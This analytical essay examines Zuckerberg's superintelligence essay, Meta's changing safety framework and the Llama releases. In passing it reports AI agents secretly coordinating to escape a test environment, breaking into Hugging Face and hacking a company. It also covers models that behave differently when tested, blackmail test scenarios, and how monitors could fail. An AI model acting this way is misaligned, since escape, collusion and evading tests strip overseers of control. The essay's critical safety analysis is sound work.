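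This record is some evidence that few people want to cause mass death. But it comes from a period when people who wanted to do so often lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and harmed nobody, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. An AI model that could correct such a mistake would make the historical record a poor guide to future attacks.

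Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy". Platformer replies that he never explains how this would work for an engineered pandemic, where the first example might be the catastrophe. Open weights worsen this problem because Meta could not recall the model even if it changed its policy. Zuckerberg had been more cautious in the *Journal* two weeks earlier. He defended full access as the best protection "in most cases", but treated biological risk separately and called for governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment, as the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) also reported.

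### Whether AI systems would check one another

A billion people could have a billion agents that all run on a handful of models. If twenty independent systems each have a 50% chance of missing an attack, the chance that all twenty miss it is about one in a million. If all twenty are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance is still 50%.

Models from different companies are not fully independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when built by different companies. These were test questions, and correlation may be lower when agents compete for money or power. Still, models share weaknesses because they share training data and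 methods. Zuckerberg partly anticipates the problem when he writes that several labs with differing models would improve the balance.

Many agents might also cooperate against people rather than act as rivals. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them.

People can nonetheless arrange for AI systems to check one another. Researchers in a field called AI control have experimented with using a weaker, more trusted model to watch a stronger one and refer suspicious actions to a person. That requires someone to choose the monitor, test it and act on its warnings. There is much less evidence for Zuckerberg's expectation that competing interests will produce checks "naturally".

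### Whether wide use shows alignment

Researchers generally use *alignment* to mean making an AI pursue the goals its designers, or people in general, intend. Zuckerberg defines it as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". For most tasks that sounds better than obeying a company's opinions, but it is a poor safeguard against misuse, because an AI aligned with a murderer in this sense would help with the murder. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but somebody has to set them, and he also argues against imposing central values on everyone.

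He then argues that people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". In a post on X on 15 September, he added that labs have commercial reasons to get this right, because people do not want agents that ignore their requests and because labs face liability for harm.

Those incentives are real, and mass use does expose faults that a small test team would miss. But trust can be mistaken. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company later explained that the update had looked good in trials because users seemed to like it. Similarly, billions of people use Meta's Facebook and Instagram, but few would take this as proof that the apps serve their interests.

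Ordinary use reveals even less about loss of control. An agent might book flights reliably for years and misbehave only when it has a realistic chance of escaping supervision, and billions of successful bookings would not show this. OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of Meta's models had also hacked another company during testing.

### Self-improving AI

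The most important and weakest passage in the essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Zuckerberg argues that once this is possible, any lab that does not let its AI direct substantial computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. But a self-improving system might find ways to get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". It could then surpass everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

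His remedy is for labs and cloud companies to build so much capacity that they can stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" to people's goals. On his own figure, this does not work. Let *s* be the share of the world's computing power that a self-improving system uses, and let *k* be how many times more efficiently it uses that power than everyone else. Its effective power is *ks*, against 1 − *s* for everyone else, so it gains the upper hand when

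ks > 1 − s, which means s > 1/(1 + k)

If the system's efficiency advantage, *k*, is 100, it needs just under 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else. If people keep 80% and self-improvement gets 20%, the system has 2,000 units of effective power against their 80, or 25 times as much. An 80% share protects people only if the system's efficiency advantage stays below four.

Labs could try to preserve people's advantage by sharing the gains, but in practice a delay would weaken it. If labs immediately applied each discovery to the computers serving the public, both sides would become 100 times more efficient and people would keep 80% of the effective power. But if efficiency doubled every month and each improvement took two months to reach the public, the self-improving system would stay four times more efficient, enough to cancel people's advantage entirely. I chose these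 rates for illustration, but Zuckerberg himself calls a two-month lead over rivals "incredibly valuable". Sharing would also make the agents guarding people's interests depend on designs from the system they have to restrain.

Zuckerberg also says that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" directing and advancing its own goals. This is not true by definition, because a lab could set the goal, such as cheaper training, and have people approve each change, although competition would tempt it to remove the slow human step. He argues that an AI directing its own goals is "not inherently harmful", even if those goals are not fully aligned with many people's, as long as people hold the balance of power. LeCun had offered the reassurance that machines would have only the drives people gave them. Zuckerberg has given up that reassurance, so his argument depends on people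 keeping the balance of power.

Zuckerberg adds that labs should monitor a self-improving system's objectives and coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. Such signs are easy to miss when models recognise tests and behave differently in them. He also does not explain in the essay how rival labs would coordinate, or how quickly.

If labs that neglect self-improvement fall behind, every lab also has an incentive to devote more computing power to it than promised. An enforceable agreement could help, but in September Zuckerberg distanced Meta from Dario Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In his post, he said that Meta had committed the significant majority of its computing power to serving people and that other labs could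 do the same. Outsiders would struggle to check such a promise, because a computer that helps an engineer at an AI lab write code is serving a person but may also be speeding up work on the next model.

### Whether people would stay in control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Zuckerberg's plan leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". After the recent hacking incidents, he asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thought anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Even a stable balance among superintelligent systems could leave people with little power over any of them.

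Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explained how this could happen without a rebellion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, the pressure to serve people weakens. Competition makes this worse, because a business that waits for a person to approve each decision will lose to one that lets its agents act. So even if everyone owned an obedient agent, they might still feel compelled to let it decide almost everything.

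Zuckerberg could answer that people already control organisations full of experts who know more than they do. Shareholders, for example, can vote, sue managers and dismiss them without understanding everything the managers do. This is a good reply while the agents are only somewhat better than people. But it depends on people recognising bad work and finding a replacement they trust, and both would be difficult if every available auditor were another AI they could not understand. Zuckerberg also expects people to remain economically important, because computing power will be scarce and better used for invention than for replacing existing jobs. He may be right about employment for some time, but people could be employed without being in charge.

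Aguirre argues instead that superintelligence should not be built. In the subtitle of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls for closing the "gates" to it and building something else. In a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, he argued for purpose-built AI tools under meaningful human control, with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. He shares Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power, but he also said that the race to superintelligence can itself concentrate power.

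Enforcing a ban on building superintelligence would require governments to monitor large computing centres. A government could abuse that authority, so Zuckerberg's worry about central control has some force here. But governments already restrict nuclear material and dangerous pathogens without becoming dictatorships. And his argument against concentrating superintelligence in the hands of an elite does not apply to a rule that nobody may build it.

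### How much of this is dismissal

Zuckerberg appears to think the danger from AI is real. In his essay, he names existential risk in a heading, says AI might put humanity "in peril", and describes how one system could overpower everyone. He also writes that neither he nor anyone else should alone decide how superintelligence is deployed, and promises Meta's independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) oversimplified the essay by describing it as an argument that the most common concerns about AI are overblown.

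Zuckerberg dismisses the risk by ranking it below others. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk others discuss. In the essay he says that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a larger and longer-lasting national security problem for the United States than any specific issue in AI development. Loss of control would be permanent and could kill everyone, so this ranking makes sense only if he considers loss of control very unlikely, but he neither estimates its probability nor argues that it is low.

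I think Zuckerberg's essay mainly rejects the usual remedies. He opposes withholding capabilities from individuals, aligning models with a central set of values, and any policy that delays American releases "even by a month", although he concedes that a longer delay might be safer when American labs are well ahead. These positions alone do not amount to dismissing catastrophic risk. Platformer notes that his policy proposals would also help Meta build data centres, defend its use of training data in court, and learn from rivals' models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Meta's interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, and its main problem is that the balance he proposes could fail in the very case he describes.

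### Alexandr Wang on keeping people in charge

Some senior people at Meta sounded more worried than Zuckerberg. In July 2026, Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, joined more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government for a framework to slow AI development, according to Platformer. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a warning after an Anthropic employee announced a proof, produced with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

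Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang doubted people could stay in charge of unrestrained recursive self-improvement or control a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. Wang also said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described the handover remark as part of a dispute among AI companies. Her sources said that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, transfer authority to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic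 processes. Wang did not name Anthropic. His remark contrasted Meta favourably with a rival, but his doubts about control apply equally to Meta.

Wang's remarks are also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's case. Wang complained of "lazy thinking" in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable, but Zuckerberg had written in the *Journal* that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist". Wang's doubt about a vastly superior system would also apply to the product Zuckerberg wants to give everyone, if it ever became that capable. When the podcaster Jon Favreau called on politicians to stop labs from handing control to machines, Wang defended Meta's safety work and cited Zuckerberg's appeal to devote most computing power to people. If self-improvement brought the hundredfold gain that Zuckerberg considers possible, devoting most computing power to people would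 not keep them in control.

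## Meta's written safety framework and how its limits changed

Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for doing so under the Seoul commitments. It issued a rewritten version on 7 April 2026, and by October it was citing a framework with a third name. The April version covers more models because Meta lowered the bar for calling a model dangerous. Meta also added loss of control to the catastrophes it tests for. The new rules let Meta do more with dangerous models, since they replace the instructions "Stop" and "Do not release" with instructions to proceed once safeguards work.

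### From a catastrophe to a decision

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards, whereas many companies start with a dangerous ability and decide how to respond if a model has it. These outcomes include the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could bring it about. In one scenario, a small group of such people learns enough to carry out a complex laboratory procedure. The experts then work out what a model would need in order to help, such as graduate-level biology and the ability to explain it to novices.

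Meta then tests for those abilities, starting with quick tests meant to rule out danger. A model that does too well on them moves on to slower ones, such as red-teaming, in which specialists try to extract dangerous help, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. Testers typically use a version without safeguards, and may train it never to refuse, because they want to know the most it could do. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also trains the model further in the dangerous subject, as a malicious user might.

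Meta uses the results to assign one of three risk thresholds: moderate or lower, high, or critical. If the threshold is high or critical, Meta must add mitigations, such as trained refusals or filters. Testers attack those safeguards, reviewers estimate the remaining risk, and executives approve the model, ask for more tests, or require more safeguards. Meta also promises to publish a "preparedness report" on each frontier release, with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a blog post dated one day after the new version, Meta commits to the same standards whether a model is open-weight, available through an API, or closed.

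Testing a model without its safeguards is good practice, especially when its weights are open, because users can then remove the safeguards. But the method covers only catastrophes that somebody has thought of, and Meta acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot anticipate every scenario.

### A lower bar for danger

In version 1.1 of what it then called the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) rated a model critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In 2026, the main standard became whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a substantially contributing one as "a material factor". (Version 1.1 has the same date as the original framework, and Meta's change log does not list it separately.)

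The word "uniquely" was a serious weakness because it made a model's risk rating depend on what else was available. If two companies had models that could guide the same attack, arguably neither would be unique, so a model's rating could fall because a rival had released an equally dangerous one.

Still, the change is smaller than the change log implies. Meta describes "uniquely enable" as the old primary standard for both high and critical ratings, but in 2025 it already rated a model high if it gave "significant uplift", which is close to a material factor. The lower standard mainly affects the critical rating, which a model can now receive if its continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario.

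Meta also made a useful change that it left out of the log. In 2025 it included only outcomes that nobody could already achieve "with existing tools and resources". In 2026 it specified that those tools do not include general-purpose AI, which favours the stricter comparison, between a new model and no AI. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with textbooks and the internet, 20% with the best existing model, and 25% with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 5 compared with existing AI. The smaller figure is the marginal risk, which can mislead over a series of releases. However, the glossary still allows the control group in an uplift study to use existing AI models.

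The hacking scenarios changed too. In 2025 the main one required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art security, without human help. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *meta frontier ai framework*, objected that this threshold seemed very high. This was a good objection, because many hospitals and town councils have much weaker security, and a model could do enormous damage without meeting the threshold. In 2026 Meta changed the target to an organisation with typical security for its kind, but the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

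Finally, Meta widened the range of models that the framework covers. The 2025 version applied only to forthcoming models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so if Meta fell behind its competitors, it could release a fairly dangerous model without applying the rules. A model now also counts as frontier if it is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic-risk area than Meta's existing models, or if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta used about 38% of that amount, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

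### What replaced "stop"

The two versions tell Meta to respond to each rating as follows:

| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development; only a small number of experts have access | Develop with mitigations; heightened access controls |
| High | Do not release; only a core research team has access | Deploy with mitigations; heightened access controls |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

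The labels in Meta's 2025 framework sounded more absolute than the rules behind them. If a model was rated high-risk, Meta had to reduce the risk to moderate and could then release it. The 2026 framework changed the label but kept mostly the same rule for these models. Meta may deploy one only after showing that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

The difference is larger for critical models. In 2025 Meta promised to pause development and investigate as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. The 2026 table has no automatic pause. It allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but does not define those levels.

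Under a firmer condition elsewhere in the document, Meta will continue developing a critical model only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It describes the security that such a model needs as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". On a strict reading, that amounts to a pause, but an executive who wanted to keep training could rely on the looser wording in the table.

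Meta also loosened its access rules, replacing a limit to a few experts with "heightened access controls." Outsiders could in principle check the earlier limit, for instance by interviewing staff. The new wording could cover almost any restriction, which makes compliance harder to check.

In both versions, Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The technical limit is reasonable, since no company can make theft impossible, but the commercial one lets Meta forgo a protection because it costs too much. Neither version attaches this condition to high-risk models, so Meta has allowed itself more discretion over the most dangerous category. The condition applies only to securing the weights, and doesn't permit Meta to release a critical model because holding it back would be expensive.

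### One model under both versions

A Meta model might be able to get past standard defences and into a large organisation's network without setting off an alert, but fail against a fully patched network with the best security. Under the 2025 rules, this model would not have completed the hacking scenario. Meta's reviewers could rate it high if they thought it gave attackers significant uplift, or they could rate it moderate and publish the weights. Under the 2026 rules, one undetected success on a realistic, difficult test of this kind is enough for a high rating, and Meta would have to add safeguards and show that they worked.

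Suppose the same model can carry out a hidden task while appearing to do only the work it was given. This would not affect its rating under the 2025 version, which has no category for it. Under the 2026 version, it would lead to harder tests, and Meta would have to consider a rating of high or critical if the model could also identify and evade the systems that monitor it.

In a hypothetical case, further training enables a model to guide a well-funded group through making a biological weapon that the group could not otherwise make. Meta still plans to publish the weights, so users could train away the model's refusals, and no other safeguard is adequate. Both the 2025 and 2026 versions of Meta's framework would classify this model as critical. The 2025 version would have required Meta to stop training it, restrict access to a few experts and investigate whether some other obstacle would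 still prevent the catastrophe. The 2026 version would let Meta argue for continuing if it judged the risk acceptable.

Under either version, Meta could also drop the open release, offer the model only through its own servers, and assess it again. In both, Meta assesses whether it can mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and a company has many more ways to protect a model it controls. Meta is more likely to detect this imaginary model's dangers under the 2026 rules, but less clearly bound to stop training the model.

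### The test limits

The 2025 version contained few numbers. The Forum post called its commitment "very high-level" and compared it to OpenAI's framework. Meta had said in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively. In 2026 it published some limits anyway, most of them as examples that it may revise.

For hacking, Meta begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a system. The model gets ten attempts at each one, and a single success counts. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rules out a high rating. Suppose that all the challenges are equally hard and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The model then reaches the limit when

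1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75, which means p ≈ 0.13

A model that succeeds on only 13% of its individual attempts would therefore reach 75%, which makes the limit a cautious first screen. Meta provisionally rates any model that reaches the limit as high, and will not deploy it as planned until it has gone through harder tests. The high rating might stand only if the model completes a realistic network attack undetected, or produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

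The biological limits are much less cautious. BioTIER, a test from the nonprofit SecureBio, includes questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. Meta's example of an acceptable result for a model above the moderate threshold is that it refuses or responds safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of tricks to get around refusals. A model could meet that standard while giving unsafe responses 60% of the time to attackers using these tricks. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

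That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model that refuses a question once is more likely to refuse it again. Getting an unsafe response is also far from building a weapon, and Meta writes that it may raise the limit for more capable models. Even so, the 40% figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's requirement for "strong additional evidence" that safeguards can withstand attack.

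The Forum post also called Meta's safeguards unpromising. It listed several from the 2025 version, including fine-tuning, misuse filters, blocking users by location, and staged release. Most of these are useless once someone has downloaded the weights. The 2026 version addresses this problem more directly. For an open release, Meta plans to test its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model. If Meta does this strictly, it could hardly publish the weights of a high-risk model that relies mainly on refusing harmful requests.

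Meta's example limits for loss of control are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, two tests of model behaviour. MASK, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Alexandr Wang's former company, Scale AI, establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Agentic Misalignment is Anthropic's set of simulated office scenarios in which a model can, for instance, blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. On the usual scoring, a model could lie in 60% of the MASK cases and misbehave in half of Anthropic's scenarios and still be within both limits.

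These tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not show how often a model would lie or blackmail people in ordinary use. Meta also treats the scores as only one part of a "holistic assessment". Still, a company that plans to give billions of people an agent with access to their messages should want a much lower rate. To make the scores more reliable, Meta checks whether models can detect that they are being tested, and withholds some tests from the teams that train the models.

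### Loss of control and the footnote

Meta uses essentially the usual definition of loss of control. It concentrates on the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and to monitor it afterwards, two protections that would have to fail in many loss-of-control scenarios. It does not try to list all the disasters that a loss of control might cause.

Evaluation could fail if AI development outpaced Meta's testing, or if models behaved well in tests but differently in use. Monitoring could fail if a system disabled its monitors or learned to appear harmless. This approach is sensible because Meta can notice that its controls are weakening without having to guess how an uncontrolled system would cause harm.

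The tests come in two stages. A model moves on to the second, harder stage if it can, for example, consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. By late 2026 the leading models were far beyond that point. The second stage tests whether a model can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated well beyond its historical rate. One suggested sign of acceleration is that models repeatedly reach the top of new benchmarks in several subjects within six months of publication.

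In a footnote to this part, Meta writes that "we assume that catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended. Meta considers it unrealistic to expect that a system outside human control would always behave as planned. The word "eventually" matters because almost any constant yearly risk becomes very large over time if nobody can correct the system. Meta gives no figure, but if such a system had a 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

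The company's best-known figures talk about AI risk quite differently. In the essay Meta published four months later, Zuckerberg found it "surprising" that discourse from many AI developers is "so filled with doom". LeCun, Meta's chief scientist until late 2025, calls an AI takeover science fiction. Neither flatly contradicts the footnote, which concerns what would follow a loss of control, not how likely one is. Zuckerberg could accept it and still be optimistic because he expects people to stay in control.

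In the footnote where he discusses self-improving AI, he argues that an AI directing its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as people hold the balance of power. This makes his essay harder to reconcile with the framework, which contains no such reassurance. Meta assumes that if people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful system, the result will eventually be catastrophic. It makes no exception for systems that other people's AI might hold in check.

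### Catastrophes without a threshold

Meta includes a risk in the framework only if its outcome meets four criteria. The outcome must be plausible, with a path to it that Meta can simulate. It must be catastrophic, and it must be "net new", meaning impossible today without general-purpose AI. Finally, it must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will not qualify, for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves them to its other safety processes.

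This has a practical reason, since a company can't set a test limit for something it can't test. But the first criterion treats a risk that Meta cannot simulate as though it were implausible, when the simulations may just not be good enough yet. The criterion also makes the framework weakest on the dangers that are hardest to measure.

Gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they are no longer in charge, is an example. It might pass the last criterion, because a slow change can still be irreversible. Meta's April framework lists it among "emerging" risks that need more research, but sets no threshold for it. Staff could come to depend on AI to supervise other AI, lose the skill to do it themselves, and be unable to step in when something goes wrong. Wang, who supervised the framework, warned of much the same danger in November 2026, when he spoke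 against a "handover" of society to AI.

The same list includes escape, which Meta describes as an AI copying its own weights out of the company, or acquiring money and computing power to pursue its objectives. Meta again sets no threshold. Within months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing. Both incidents suggest that Meta should have set a containment threshold sooner, although neither was a permanent loss of control.

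Meta also sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, because it considers the materials harder to get than the knowledge. This is a better reason for leaving them out, since a model cannot supply enriched uranium.

### Who approves a release

Under the 2025 framework, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The 2026 version gives the job to the Chief AI Officer, Wang, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, which is an improvement because the public now knows who is responsible. One passage allows either of them to approve a model, but another requires Wang's approval, so the director apparently cannot veto a release he approves.

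Wang, who has the final say on whether a model is safe, also leads the division that builds the models, so he has a strong interest in launching them on time. He supervises the director and is responsible for giving the director enough staff, money and computing power. The complaints process has a similar weakness. Meta promises to protect employees who report breaches of the framework and to let them report anonymously, but the reports ultimately go to Wang and the director, as well as to internal governance staff.

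Under the April version, Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general but has no vote on individual models. Zuckerberg promised more in his August essay, saying the independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases. Wang would then have to apply criteria approved by the board. That would be a real but limited check, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can choose the directors.

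In October, Meta announced that it had evaluated a new open-weight model under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but does not state those thresholds or mention the board. It refers readers to a separate post on the framework and to a model card with detailed results. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so it published the weights, which it cannot recall, before that report. The announcement is no evidence that Zuckerberg kept his promise about the board, and the framework's new name alone does not show whether Meta kept the limits it had set in April.

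Outsiders have little power over these decisions. Meta consults external experts "where appropriate", and acknowledges in a footnote that work on certain catastrophic risks will "necessarily" involve government officials. Yet Stanciuc (2026), citing a *New York Times* story, reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI and Google were already taking part. Meta had not broken its own rules, because the reviews were voluntary and the footnote concerns planning for threats, not testing finished models. But government testers with no stake in a launch would have been an obvious remedy for Wang's conflict of interest.

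### Whether the law explains the changes

Meta had legal reasons to rewrite its framework, whatever its leaders believed. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

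Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta declined in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. He was opposing a remedy, not dismissing the risk. Meta still has to obey the Act itself, and many of its April 2026 changes resemble one or both sets of rules:

| Meta's April 2026 version | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
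|---|---|---|
| Covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Uses the same figure and also counts later training | Covers models that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
| Adds loss of control | Lists a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk | Names loss of control as a risk to assess |
| Promises a public report on each frontier release | Requires a public report at release | Requires a report to the EU's AI Office |
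| Promises authorities summaries of the risks from internal use | Requires regular summaries to a state agency | Requires risk assessment during development |
| Plans an anonymous channel for staff reports | Requires an anonymous channel | Discourages retaliation against staff who raise concerns |
| Allows development of critical models only if risks are acceptable | Leaves the limits to the company | Allows development only if risks are acceptable |

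Some of the wording also matches. Meta's complaints policy covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. Meta promises to update the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it. The Code sets nearly the same test in nearly identical words. Meta therefore appears to have borrowed from the Code, which it refused to sign, perhaps because following parts of it is an easy way to prepare for questions about the Act.

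Meta borrowed selectively from the Code. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, but Meta's framework has no such category, a notable omission for the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Code generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, whereas Meta decides for itself when outside experts are appropriate.

The law could also help explain why Meta dropped the word "Stop", though the wish to keep training while competitors do the same is at least as good a reason. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. An unconditional promise is riskier than a flexible one because a breach is easier to prove. But the fine is small for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, or more than $1 million every three minutes.

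The timing also suggests that Meta added loss of control to its framework more because of the law than because its leaders believed in the risk. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and would raise novel safety concerns, but Meta made the change eight months later, when SB 53 was already in force. The delay may have had other causes, since Wang had only arrived in June 2025 and was reorganising the company's AI research.

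Other changes went beyond what the law required. SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds, so it did not oblige Meta to lower its threshold for what counts as dangerous, publish its test limits or exclude existing AI from the "net new" comparison. It also did not require the "model spec" that Meta promised, a public description of how its models should behave, including that they should accept shutdown. No law required the footnote on loss of control. The most likely explanation is that some of the people who wrote the framework take the danger more seriously than Zuckerberg does in public.

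## The Llama models and the decision to publish their weights

Between February 2023 and April 2025, Meta released four generations of its Llama language models. It meant to restrict access to the first, but the weights leaked within days. Meta published the weights of the next three for almost anyone to download. It tested the third generation for catastrophic misuse in some detail and published much less about the fourth.

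### The first LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model's weights). Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, and that the largest version was competitive with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that the largest version did worse than PaLM and Chinchilla on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. GPT-3 was nearly three years old when LLaMA was announced. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, scored 86% on MMLU, against 63% for the largest LLaMA.

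Meta said it was sharing the model for research, in the hope that outsiders would speed up progress and help fix known faults such as toxic and biased output. It had measured those faults but published no test of whether LLaMA could help with weapons or hacking. The licence allowed only research use, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), and Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved.

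This arrangement depended on every recipient keeping the files private. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan (*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, Computing). A torrent lets users copy a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. A week later, a programmer released software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop.

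### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared not to have made "any meaningful risk assessment" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights, why Meta had not offered access through its own servers, and whether it had any policy on when to keep a model from the public.

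As evidence of weak safeguards, the senators described a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note. This is a poor measure of danger, since a fraudster can write such a note unaided. LLaMA was also a raw text predictor that Meta had not trained to refuse anything. But that supports the senators' complaint about the release, because anyone who obtained the leaked files could use the model without first having to remove any refusal training.

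The senators also accepted that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed ones could entrench a few large companies. VentureBeat reported that some open-source advocates nonetheless saw the letter as a threat. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the outlet, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. The senators' best question was about a policy for withholding models, and Meta did not publish such a policy until it released its first safety framework 20 months later.

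### Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Its executives had privately weighed competition and legal liability, but Meta publicly said that releasing models openly would benefit society on balance if developers did it safely. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 69% on the MMLU benchmark, about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but far below GPT-4.

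Meta took more care with Llama 2. It trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, and more than 350 people red-teamed them. Meta wrote in its paper on the models that tests of whether they could help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons had produced only "marginal" findings. It did not describe those tests or give figures, so readers had to trust its judgement.

Meta also delayed a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. This was a rare case in these years of Meta withholding weights for a stated safety reason. Meta published the larger 70-billion version straight away, so it had not held back the smaller model for being too capable.

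### Llama 3.1 and the uplift studies

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which nearly matched the best closed models, on 23 July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when people compared its answers with those of rival models, it was about level with a GPT-4 version from January 2024 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models then available. Zuckerberg published his letter defending open-source AI on the day of the release.

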